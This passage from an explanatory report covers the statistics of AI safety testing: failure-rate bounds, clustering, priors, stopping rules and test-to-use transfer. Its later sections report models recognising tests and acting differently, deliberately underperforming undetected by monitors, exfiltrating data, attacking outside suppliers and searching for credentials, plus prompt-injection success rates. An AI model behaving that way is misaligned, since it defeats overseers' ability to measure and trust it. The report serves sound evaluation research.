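The correction for chance matters most when failures are rare. Suppose two people each label the same 1,000 runs and each find three leaks, but not the same three. They agree on 994 runs, or 99.4%, which sounds excellent, yet they don't agree on a single leak. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two graders, exposes the problem:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

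Two people who each flagged three runs at random would also be expected to agree on about 99.4% of all runs, so kappa is about zero.

The right statistic for measuring agreement depends on the number of graders and the type of labels. Caban recommends Cohen's kappa when the same two graders put every run into unordered categories, and Fleiss' kappa when there are three or more graders. Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered scales and missing labels. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 when the labels will decide a release, and 0.70 for other safety scoring. The psychiatrists' highest alpha was 0.21. These minimums are one author's proposals, and a team that adopts them is still judging how much disagreement to accept.

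High agreement shows that graders apply a definition consistently, but they can still all miss the same leak if, for example, their list of signs is incomplete. Caban similarly points out that graders can agree with each other about simulated customers who do not behave like real ones.

When agreement is low, the instructions may be vague, a grader may be careless, or the graders may have different values, and the agreement score alone can't distinguish these causes. The team can rewrite vague instructions, but if the graders' values differ, it has to choose between them. Averaging the ratings hides that choice. Jafari and colleagues found that averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings gave a steadier number, but that number might not match any psychiatrist's own view.

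For the office agent, two people could label each flagged run separately, and a third could settle any disagreements. The team should report how often the first two agreed before anyone discussed the cases. It should also keep a list of the disputed runs, because these show where the definition of a leak needs refining.

### Choosing the denominator

The same labels can give very different leak rates depending on whether we count runs or templates. If the agent's two leaks came from different templates, it leaked in 0.17% of runs but in 1.7% of templates. An agent that leaked in 60 of 1,200 runs would have leaked in 5% of runs. It would also have leaked in 5% of templates if six templates caused a leak every time, but in 50% if 60 templates caused one leak each.

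The claim about the office agent concerns the share of tasks that end in a leak. The agent will attempt each task only once in use, so the team should count runs. Counting templates is useful for repairs because it shows how many different situations lead to leaks. The team should also report how many runs involved a customer record, because a test with many tasks that don't involve one would make the agent look safer than it is.

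For a dangerous ability, testers often count the tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. This suits cases where a misuser can keep trying and needs only one success. The score depends heavily on k, since a system that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Readers therefore can't interpret the score without knowing k. Anthropic's count of four prompts for Claude 2 was hard to interpret for a similar reason.

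### Fixing the rules in advance

Each of these rules is defensible, so a team that has already seen the results can always justify the one it prefers. The developer of the office agent might sincerely believe that a broken tool makes a run invalid. But once the developer knows that both leaks came from runs with a broken tool, neither it nor a reader can tell whether it would have excluded those runs if they had had no leaks.

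The team should therefore register its analysis plan along with its claim. The plan would state the settings, the denominator, what makes a run invalid, how to treat cheating and remarks about the test, and who will settle disputed labels.

No plan covers everything, so it should also name someone to decide unforeseen cases. That person should see the error logs but not the labels. If the office agent's plan did not cover broken tools and everyone has already seen the leaks, the team can no longer make a blind decision, so it should publish both results (no confirmed leaks in 1,000 runs and two in 1,200) and explain the difference.

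A plan for a single test is not enough if the team tests many versions of the system. *nostalgebraist's shortform* raised this problem about Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which described running the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide that training. If a company keeps training until enough tests pass, the version it releases is certain to have passed most of them, whether or not it is safe. nostalgebraist inferred this stopping rule, which Anthropic had not stated.

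Repeated testing makes a pass more likely even if the model doesn't change. Suppose every version of the office agent leaks in one task in a thousand. If the runs are independent, each version has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a leak. If the team tests five versions, there is a 90% chance that at least one will do so. The team can avoid this by choosing a version first, then writing new templates for the final test and running it once.

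## Calculating what the sample says about failure rates

The office agent's team has counted no confirmed leaks in 1,000 runs. The agent might still leak, but a clean test makes high leak rates implausible. The team can calculate an upper bound, the highest leak rate still compatible with the data at a chosen confidence level. This is the easiest step to formalise between test and release, because everyone who starts from the same counts and assumptions gets the same answer.

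### The zero-failure bound

The reasoning that turned 299 clean runs into a limit of 1% works for any number of runs. If the agent leaks in a fraction p of tasks and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, the team rules out every value of p that makes this less than 5%, so the bound is the value that gives exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

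For 1,000 runs this gives 0.30%. The shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of runs, gives nearly the same result because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

At 10,000 tasks a day, the upper bound of 0.30% on the leak rate means up to 30 leaks a day. The true number may be much lower, but the team can't promise fewer based on this test. The grader also misses one leak in ten, so the team has to divide the bound by 0.9, which raises it to 0.33%.

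If the team counts all 1,200 runs, which include two leaks, it needs the Clopper-Pearson method, a more general version of the same reasoning. The bound is now the leak rate at which 1,200 runs would produce two or fewer leaks just 5% of the time. That rate is about 0.52%, or 52 leaks a day.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many teams calculated bounds this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below their system's true failure rate. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this agent leaks in fewer than 0.30% of tasks. To say that, the team would need a view, formed before the test, about which leak rates were likely.

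The formula also shows how many clean runs a given bound requires.

| Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks at 10,000 tasks a day | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 a day | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 a day | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 a day | 29,956 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1 every ten days | 299,572 |

The last row amounts to 30 days of the agent's real workload, without a single leak.

Each leak during the test increases the number of runs needed to establish the same bound. To reach 0.30%, the team would need about 1,580 runs in total after one leak and about 2,100 after two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying systems trained by trial and error, notes that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

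### Ten runs of one template

So far the calculation has treated the 1,000 runs as independent, but they come from 100 templates with ten runs each. An agent that handles a template safely once will probably do so again, so a repeat provides less information than a run of a new template.

Failures can cluster strongly. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measured how often AI agents do damage in business tasks such as closing a case or setting up an account. Runs were grouped, with each group repeating one task. One model did damage in 26 of 208 runs, all in three of the 20 groups. In those three groups, it did damage in 12, 10 and 4 of 16 runs.

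Statisticians measure clustering with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. If one run of a template leaks, another run of that template leaks with probability p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall leak rate. When leaks are rare, this is close to ρ, so if ρ is 0.3 and a template has leaked once, each further run has about a 30% chance of leaking. At ρ = 0 the runs are independent, and at ρ = 1 each template leaks either always or never.

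The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, where m is the number of runs per template:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten runs per template and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 1,000 runs therefore give about as much information as 270 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.30% to 1.1%. If ρ is 1, they give only as much information as 100 independent runs, one per template, and the bound is about 3%, or 300 leaks a day.

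Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. This model gives each template its own leak rate and assumes the rates follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For the office agent, with ρ still at 0.3, the model gives a bound of about 0.7%. This differs from the design-effect bound because ρ fixes how alike two runs of the same template are, but not how leak rates are spread across templates.

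A sample with no leaks does not show what the correlation ρ is. Every template has ten clean runs out of ten, which is possible at any value of ρ. Someone therefore has to choose a value and justify it, usually with data from elsewhere.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that handle email, calendars and documents, offers a rough guide to how strongly runs of the same task are correlated. In a pilot study, its developers ran each task 30 times to check how consistent the scores were. The reliability of a ten-run average was at least 0.84 on all three of their measures, which implies a correlation of at least about 0.34 between single runs. But with full instructions, these agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of the safety runs, and much rarer failures might cluster differently.

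How much clustering matters depends on the claim. If the team only wants to bound the average leak rate across these 100 templates, all 1,000 runs count and the 0.30% bound holds. If the claim covers "tasks like these", the templates are a sample of only 100.

A team that can do 1,000 runs should therefore write more templates. If it wrote 1,000 templates independently and ran each once, the bound would be 0.30% whatever the correlation within templates. By the design-effect formula, even unlimited repeats of the existing 100 templates would give only as much information as 333 independent runs at ρ = 0.3.

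### Different methods, different assumptions

The exact bound is one of several ways to calculate a limit on the failure rate from a clean test. The table shows the results of four methods for the office agent's 1,000 clean runs, with one method repeated for three different starting beliefs.

| Method | Assumptions | Limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classical exact bound | Independent runs | 0.30% |
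| Bayesian estimate, flat prior | Independent runs; before the test, every leak rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely | 0.30% |
| Bayesian estimate, prior from an older version | Independent runs; the older version's 5 leaks in 1,000 runs count as evidence about the new one | 0.52% |
| Bayesian estimate, confident prior | Independent runs; earlier knowledge is worth 10,000 clean runs | 0.03% |
| Hierarchical model (beta-binomial) | Templates are a random sample; their leak rates follow a beta distribution; ρ = 0.3 | 0.7% |
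| Hoeffding inequality | Independent results, each scored between 0 and 1 | 3.9% |

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible leak rates, and updates it with the test results. Here the prior can be a beta distribution with two settings, a and b, which become a + k and b + n − k after k leaks in n runs. The prior therefore works like a record of imaginary earlier runs. This method gives the statement most readers want, that the leak rate is below the limit with 95% probability. But in the table, the same clean test gives a limit of 0.52% or 0.03%, depending on what the team believed beforehand. A team that uses the confident prior has to justify the 10,000 earlier clean runs it assumes.

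A hierarchical model gives each template its own leak rate and uses a distribution to describe how those rates vary. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes the benefit as partial pooling, in which the estimate for each group combines its own data with information from the other groups. The estimate for a template with only three runs therefore also uses data from the other templates, which makes it less likely to be extreme by chance. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses the beta-binomial version for accuracy tests, where the prior reduces the noise from tasks with few questions.

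Official bodies have adopted such models. Evaluation data usually has several levels, such as repeated runs of each question and questions grouped by subject area. Conventional analysis ignores these levels and can therefore over- or underestimate an AI model's abilities, so the UK's AI Security Institute built a framework called HiBayES to account for them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, uses a related kind of statistical model to separate the sources of variation in test scores and to estimate how hard each question is.

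These models are most useful when the sample includes some failures. With no leaks, the data contain almost no information about how templates differ, so the answer depends largely on what is assumed about those differences. The 0.7% in the table, for example, depends on someone's choice of 0.3.

By the Hoeffding inequality, the probability that the true average exceeds the average observed over n runs by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), or 3.9% for 1,000 runs. That is 13 times the exact bound, because the inequality has to hold for any set of scores between 0 and 1, including widely varying ones. It suits a grader that scores the severity of each leak from 0 to 1, but it wastes information when the only results are "leak" and "no leak".

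The bootstrap, a popular method for estimating uncertainty, doesn't work when a sample contains no failures. It draws new samples from the observed results, so if those are all zeros, every new sample is too. In *ClawsBench*, five of six models took no unsafe actions when they had no added instructions, and the bootstrap interval for each is 0% to 0%. With 24 safety tasks and five runs of each, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 2.5% if runs count as independent and 12% if only tasks do.

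### Passing the safe and failing the unsafe

A developer or regulator often wants to know whether a system shows a dangerous ability at a rate below some limit. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators assume that the rate is at or above the limit, and reject that assumption only if it would make the results very unlikely. With a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, 299 runs in which the ability never appears are enough to reject it.

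An agent that leaks in 1% or more of tasks has at most a 5% chance of passing this test. But the test can also fail an agent whose leak rate is below the limit. An agent that leaks in 0.5% of tasks has a 78% chance of leaking at least once in 299 runs, and one that leaks in 0.1% still fails about a quarter of the time. The probability that a good agent passes is called the test's power, and we can raise it by running a larger test that allows a few leaks.

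Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact power curves for such tests. They apply their methods to published data and find that several widely cited reports that models lacked certain abilities were underpowered at the limits implied by the reports' own policy claims.

Comparing two versions takes even more data. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power, takes about 3,679 prompts for each version. So a team could have enough runs to bound the new version's failure rate but far too few to show that it is safer than the old one.

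Testing for several harms raises the chance that at least one bound is too low. With ten separate 95% bounds, that chance could be as high as 50%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, divides the 5% chance of error allowed for each bound by the number of bounds. For ten harms, each with no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the bound on each failure rate rises from 0.30% to 0.53%.

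### Failures too rare to test for

Kaur asks when a clean result can change a reader's mind, and the answer depends on four quantities. The first is p, the failure rate that would make the system unsafe. The second is r, the acceptable rate as a fraction of the unsafe one. The third is N, the largest number of independent trials anyone can afford. The last is τ from Kaur's release formula, the factor by which a clean result has to multiply the odds that the system is unsafe. Together they give a minimum detectable harm rate:

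p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

Kaur proves that if the unsafe rate is above p_min, some feasible number of clean trials will shift the odds by the required factor, and that if the rate is below p_min, no feasible clean test can do so, however varied its prompts. With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and a requirement only to halve the odds, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000.

For the office agent, N is 1,000. If the customer wants the odds cut to a hundredth and r is 0.5, then p_min is 0.92%. A customer who regards a failure rate of 0.1%, or ten leaks a day, as unsafe cannot get that much reassurance from this test. For that customer, 1,000 clean runs would lower a 50% probability that the agent is unsafe to 38%.

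The impossibility theorem applies only if the trials are approximately independent, the scoring rule stays fixed, and the evidence is a clean result. Clustering makes the problem worse by reducing the number of independent trials. The theorem concerns shifts in belief, so the team can still report an upper bound on the failure rate from any number of runs. The boundary also depends on r. Distinguishing an unsafe system from one that fails half as often takes about twice as many trials as distinguishing it from one that never fails.

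Kaur describes two ways to cross the boundary. One is to use a stricter scoring rule, which counts more events and so raises the rate under test. The office agent's team could count near misses, such as when the agent addresses a draft to an outsider with a record attached but corrects it before sending. Near misses would be more common than leaks, but the team would then have to argue that an agent with few near misses also has few leaks.

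The other way is to use a procedure that is much better at telling unsafe systems from safe ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. Fixed prompts, at an unsafe rate of 0.1%, would need about 4,400 clean results to match that. But if the attackers would succeed against 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence of safety than one did at the 10% rate.

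These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring the first requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them. If an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply, the messages are not independent tests, so the whole campaign counts as one trial.

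Whether a single failure suggests that a system is safe or unsafe depends on how rare failures are expected to be. In Kaur's example of 520 prompts, an unsafe system fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%. The unsafe system should produce about five failures, so a single failure favours the acceptable one. When the unsafe rate is 0.1%, one failure suggests that the system is unsafe, and it is stronger evidence of this than zero failures would be that the system is acceptable.

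In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to issue certificates based on calculated failure rates. In the first stage of their scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate covers. In the second, statistical software calculates an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. They insist that engineering cannot supply the acceptable probability, and their scheme does not work until somebody has stated it publicly.

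A software tool called RoMA tries to make up for the shortage of failures by measuring near misses. It takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, makes many small random changes to it, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each changed version. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the network would give a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and uses the Hoeffding inequality to add a margin of error.

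The method depends heavily on the scores following a bell curve. Levy and Perl report that scores from language models often fail the check for normality when the changes are typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer applies. The estimates can still be close, and in one comparison RoMA gave 94.44% where the exact answer was 94.61%. However, accuracy to a fraction of a percentage point is weak evidence that the curve holds for events as rare as one in a billion.

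Their main example is an automatic braking system held to aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They say the Hoeffding inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance. For scores between 0 and 1, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which nobody could test. The exact zero-failure bound would need about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The units also don't match, since the limit is per hour and the software measures failures per altered image.

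Levy and Perl call the braking system a proof of concept and leave full testing to future work. Their certificate also excludes deliberate attacks. The certificate would be hard to apply to the office agent, which leaks through a series of actions and has no single confidence score to measure. They are right to separate the acceptable rate from the calculation, but the calculation cannot establish limits as low as the one in their example.

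### How developers report zeros

Even the simplest bound on a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of trials. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for one zero or near-zero safety result from each of eight developers in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Only three of the selected results included a count.

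| Developer and model | Reported result | Upper bound if the units were independent random draws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one task succeeded | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges solved, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges solved, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

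The bounds in the last column favour the developers, because nobody drew these challenges at random from a wider population. Singh warns against treating the counts as independent trials. The units also differ, since OpenAI's ten are attempts at a single task and the other two developers counted whole challenges. These results may still be good evidence if the challenges were well chosen, but the argument for that depends on the content of the challenges rather than their number.

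For four other developers (Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft), the selected claim had no denominator. Microsoft reported a self-harm defect rate of 0% for Phi-4-Mini. Without the number of trials or a rounding rule, a reader can't tell whether that means no failures in 50 trials or four in 1,000, which also rounds to 0%. Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral among 50 news posts.

The audit does not measure how common such reporting is, because Singh's selection rule favoured the earliest qualifying document with a count and a result at or near zero. A developer whose selected claim lacked a denominator may also have given one elsewhere. But the eight cases show that a "zero" in a safety report can mean several things, some of which cannot be turned into a bound.

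Kaur's reporting template would fix most of this with little extra work. Developers would report the exact numbers of failures and trials, the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt, an estimate or upper limit for the correlation, and a bound that allows for clustering. They already have the counts when they finish a test.

### What somebody still has to choose

The **confidence level** is a convention. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.23% at 90% confidence, 0.30% at 95% and 0.46% at 99%. *CORE-RL* uses 90%, which requires 45 clean trials to certify a failure rate below 5%, while 95% would require 59. The right level depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, so a team might reasonably accept 90% for leaked phone numbers and insist on 99% for bank details.

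A report should also state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided. *No Task Fails Every Time* gives an upper limit of 36.9% for tasks with no damage in eight runs, which is the top of a two-sided 95% interval that allows 2.5% for error at each end. The one-sided 95% limit would be 31%.

The **unit of analysis** follows from the claim, but someone has to decide how far the claim extends. Two templates that differ only in the customer's name are hardly independent samples of office work, so the team might group them and count fewer than 100 units. If the test found no failures, its statistics can't show which templates to group.

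The **prior** matters most when data are scarce, as they always are for rare failures. A developer and a customer may hold different priors in good faith. The developer can publish the result under both, so that the customer can use the data without accepting the developer's prior.

The **stopping rule** determines when testing ends, and can change what a result means even when the counts are the same. *CORE-RL* recommends starting with a small number of runs and adding more only while certification still looks feasible. This saves money, but *AV-AIVAT* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval is not valid if the evaluator keeps checking it and stops when it looks good.

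Suppose the office agent's team wants to show a leak rate below 1%. The team passes the agent after 299 clean runs. If there is a leak, the team extends the test to 473 runs and allows one leak in total. If there is another, it extends the test to 628 runs and allows two. An agent that leaks in exactly 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing under each rule alone, but a 9.3% chance when the team applies the rules in sequence.

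A confidence sequence avoids this problem because its limits hold at every possible stopping point at once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds a simple one from the Hoeffding inequality by dividing the 5% allowance for error among all possible sample sizes, with smaller shares for larger samples. The team could then stop whenever it liked, but after 1,000 runs without a failure, its upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 9.5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test needs fewer trials. It compares how well two failure rates, fixed in advance, explain the results so far, and stops when the evidence for one is strong enough. When the dangerous ability is absent, the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test of fixed size.

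The team can register all four choices and the value of ρ before the first run. If it also publishes the counts for each template, a reader who prefers 99% confidence or a correlation of 1 can recalculate the limit.

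## Carrying a result from the test to real use

If its runs are independent, the office agent's team can say that the agent leaks in at most 0.33% of tasks like those in the test. The customer wants to know how often it will leak in the tasks its own staff set. Kaur's proof shows that calculation alone cannot extend the test result to those tasks, so the team must also assume that the test tasks resemble real ones, that the agent behaves the same when a task looks like a test, that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the leaks, that users do not adapt, and that the system does not change.

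If a premise fails, the real leak rate may be k times the tested one, and the limit becomes k × 0.33%. With k = 10, that is 3.3%, or about 330 leaks a day. Anyone can check the multiplication, but k can't be calculated from the test data. No single error has to be large for k to reach about 10. It is enough for each of the five premises to be wrong by a factor of 1.6 and for the errors to multiply.

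### Tasks that resemble real ones

A team with a log of real requests can calculate part of k. Suppose the agent leaks only when it attaches a file, and 10% of test tasks but 40% of real ones involve attachments. Then k is 4, and the team can correct for it by giving tasks with attachments more weight.

Tasks missing from the test are harder to deal with. If 5% of real tasks fit none of the test's templates, the test puts no limit on the leak rate for those tasks. In the worst case the agent leaks every time, and the overall limit is 0.95 × 0.33% + 5%, or about 530 leaks a day. Hardly anyone would believe that figure, but justifying a lower one requires an argument about those tasks.

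The most direct experiment on this premise is Williams and colleagues' replay of real ChatGPT conversations. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13, about the rate expected by chance.

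They also separated two sources of error. Using conversations from the previous model's time in service instead of the new model's would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. An office test with realistic requests could therefore still mislead if its address book or mail server works differently from the customer's. The factor of 2.5 comes from successive versions of one chatbot, so it can't be used to estimate the error from templates that a developer invented.

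### Behaviour under test

Models can usually tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, and about 5% of those from real traffic. The rate depends heavily on which kind of awareness is measured. On one set of tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes), GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every transcript as a test when asked. In its reasoning during the runs, it mentioned a test of its alignment in 27% of them, but discussed how it would be graded or overseen in 62%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

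Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. The ratio of these rates would suggest a k of about 1.6, but the suspicious episodes may have contained more obvious hazards. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode the model suspected a simulation and considered refusing, but then poured the liquid because "the eval probably wants the pour done".

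Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence. Hobbhahn reported more covert behaviour when researchers removed this awareness, and OpenAI and Apollo Research found less when they introduced reasoning about being tested. Anthropic has instead inhibited the internal activity that represents being tested. This led to "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card (the developer's safety report) quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises the results when Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, reports more cooperation with misuse but little effect on deception or power-seeking. These results suggest that k is fairly small for these models, provided that the intervention removed the awareness and changed nothing else.

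Scores can move much further when the instructions reveal what the testers care about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes three such comparisons.

| Test | Without the extra information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration at work, with a policy on when to ask the user first | GPT-5.6 Sol 14.1%, Astra 4.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol 8.8%, Astra 4.5% |
| Attacks on outside software suppliers during a simulated hacking exercise, with a more explicit ban on internet access (UK AI Security Institute) | Astra 60 of 499 runs | Astra 2 of 500 runs |
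| Falsified data labels, with an explanation of the harm they cause (Apollo Research) | Astra 17 of 10,000 runs | Astra 0 of 20,000 runs |

The explicit ban cut the rate of attacks by a factor of 30. None of these prompts stated that the model was in a test, so the results measure sensitivity to instructions rather than awareness of being tested. They still matter for the office agent because its test templates may include a reminder, missing from real requests, that customer records are confidential.

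The error can also run the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. The AI Security Institute could not tell whether Astra attacked those suppliers only because it thought they were simulated. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they overstepped. A team should therefore not assume that k is below 1 because its agent seemed to recognise the test.

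### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a measure of the gap between test and use. Testers present the same tasks in two kinds of context, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and score both by the same rule. The Evaluation Differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D the rate in contexts like real use. For leaks, a negative ED means that the agent leaks more in use, and k is P_D / P_T. To compare different behaviours, they also divide ED by the typical spread of the scores.

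In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim fails, although the test seemed to support it.

They also prove that ED cannot be calculated from an average over both kinds of context. A model that always shows a behaviour under test and never in use has the same average as one that shows it half the time in both, but ED is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. More runs do not help unless the testers report the two contexts separately.

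ED then determines what happens to the original claim.

| Verdict | Typical claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "The agent can leak", or a limit on the leak rate | An observed leak for the first; for the limit, evidence that the test makes leaks at least as likely as real use does |
| Weakened | "The agent leaks in 0.1% of tasks in use" | A measured gap too large to ignore; if its direction is known, a limit on one side survives |
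| Withdrawn | "The agent leaks in fewer than 1% of tasks in use" | Independent evidence that the gap takes the real rate past the limit |
| Undetermined | Any claim about use | No usable estimate of the gap; the report must state what would settle the matter, and readers treat the claim as weakened until then |

To reach a verdict, an auditor writes down the claim, builds a test context and a realistic one, and asks independent raters to guess which is which. The auditor then replays the tasks in the realistic context and removes suspected clues one at a time to see which change the result. If nobody can build a defensible realistic version of a task, the verdict is "undetermined".

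Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied this only to published cases. In one, Anthropic read a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in 16% of runs of a destructive-coding evaluation, against under 1% of real conversations. Nobody had measured whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, so Vishwarupe and colleagues suspend any claim of a low rate of destructive behaviour in real use and call it a candidate for withdrawal. That seems right, because recognition alone does not show whether the model's behaviour would change, or in which direction.

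The measure is hard to estimate when failures are rare. If the office agent leaks in 0.01% of test-like tasks and 0.1% of real ones, k is 10. Yet if the team ran 1,000 tasks in each context, about a third of the time it would see no leaks in either, and so no gap. Someone must also define "ordinary use", and Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if only the developer does so, the audit may support whatever the developer already wanted to claim.

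### Elicitation, users and updates

For a claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability, k depends mainly on elicitation. Testers can check the elicitation by using better tools or more attempts until the score stops rising. A score that levels off is reassuring, but the model could still be underperforming deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when instructed to, without triggering monitors built to catch it.

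More reasoning effort can also undermine the premise about test awareness. When Apollo raised Astra's reasoning effort from "xhigh" to "max", Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples, up from 41.1%. Testers who raise the effort to measure Astra's full ability may therefore get a less accurate picture of how it normally behaves. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

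Users also adapt, and attackers make repeated attempts. The security company Gray Swan estimated that 15 attempts to plant malicious instructions would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A test with one attempt per scenario would miss many of these successes. The claim about the office agent excludes attacks, but honest clerks also change their habits. After a month of good drafts, they may hand over harder jobs and stop reading what they approve. Williams and colleagues regenerated one reply per conversation, which leaves the user no chance to react. Preliminary trials with several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but such trials can't show what people do after months with an agent.

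The last premise is the easiest to test, since the team can rerun its templates after each update. It should look at leaks separately, because an overall improvement can hide a decline in one area. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but more flags for searching for credentials. The team still has to assume that it hears about every change.

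### Sound steps that do not join

Individually sound steps do not always combine into a sound argument. In a case that Reynolds invented, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and a separate study shows that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a research product's drafts. Neither figure covers omissions. If the product overlooks a controlling precedent in 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the gap, then one reviewed memo in five is defective even though both percentages are true.

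A chain can fail even when both studies measure the same thing. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of defects on average across several systems. If the best systems fail mostly by omission, which is hard to spot, and the worst mostly by inventing citations, the average overstates what review achieves for the best ones. To predict defects in the final memo from a system's benchmark score, the firm needs

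P(final defect | score) = Σ P(final defect | draft, score) × P(draft | score)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The study of reviewers supplies only P(final defect | draft). Using that in its place assumes that, once the state of the draft is known, the system's score tells you nothing more about whether review will work.

The office agent's team could make the same mistake if it took a 90% catch rate for misaddressed emails from an earlier study of clerks and cut its estimate from 33 leaks a day to about three. Those clerks may have been catching obvious typing errors, whereas the agent picks a plausible wrong contact. Multiplying five separate factors to get k has a similar flaw. If the agent recognises tests mainly because the tasks are unrealistic, correcting for both test recognition and unrealistic tasks counts part of the error twice.

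Reynolds's remedy is a projectibility declaration, which the evaluator completes before opening the final data. It records what someone observed, what they want to conclude, which differences might invalidate the inference and what evidence there is about each difference. Its main part describes both the test and the intended use. For example, a law firm in Ontario wants to use a product built on a model with a high benchmark score.

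| Field | From: the benchmark | To: the firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A named version of the model | The model with its legal database, instructions and review by lawyers |
| Population | New questions written to the benchmark's templates | Logged research requests that meet a written rule |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, tools and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
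| Outcome | A correct answer | A substantive defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the evaluation | The next six months |

No row matches, so the firm tests the product on its own files. In Reynolds's constructed results, one of 200 memos on termination clauses is defective after review. The upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the 3% limit the firm had set, so the claim is supported. After someone adds irrelevant cases to the search results, two of 200 are defective, which raises the bound to 3.11% and leaves the claim unresolved. For memos on notice periods, 18 of 200 are defective and the claim is defeated. The local test replaces the benchmark score in all three verdicts.

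The declaration would show similar mismatches for the office agent, whose test used templates and covered no clerks. It cannot show how much each mismatch matters.

### How large k would have to be

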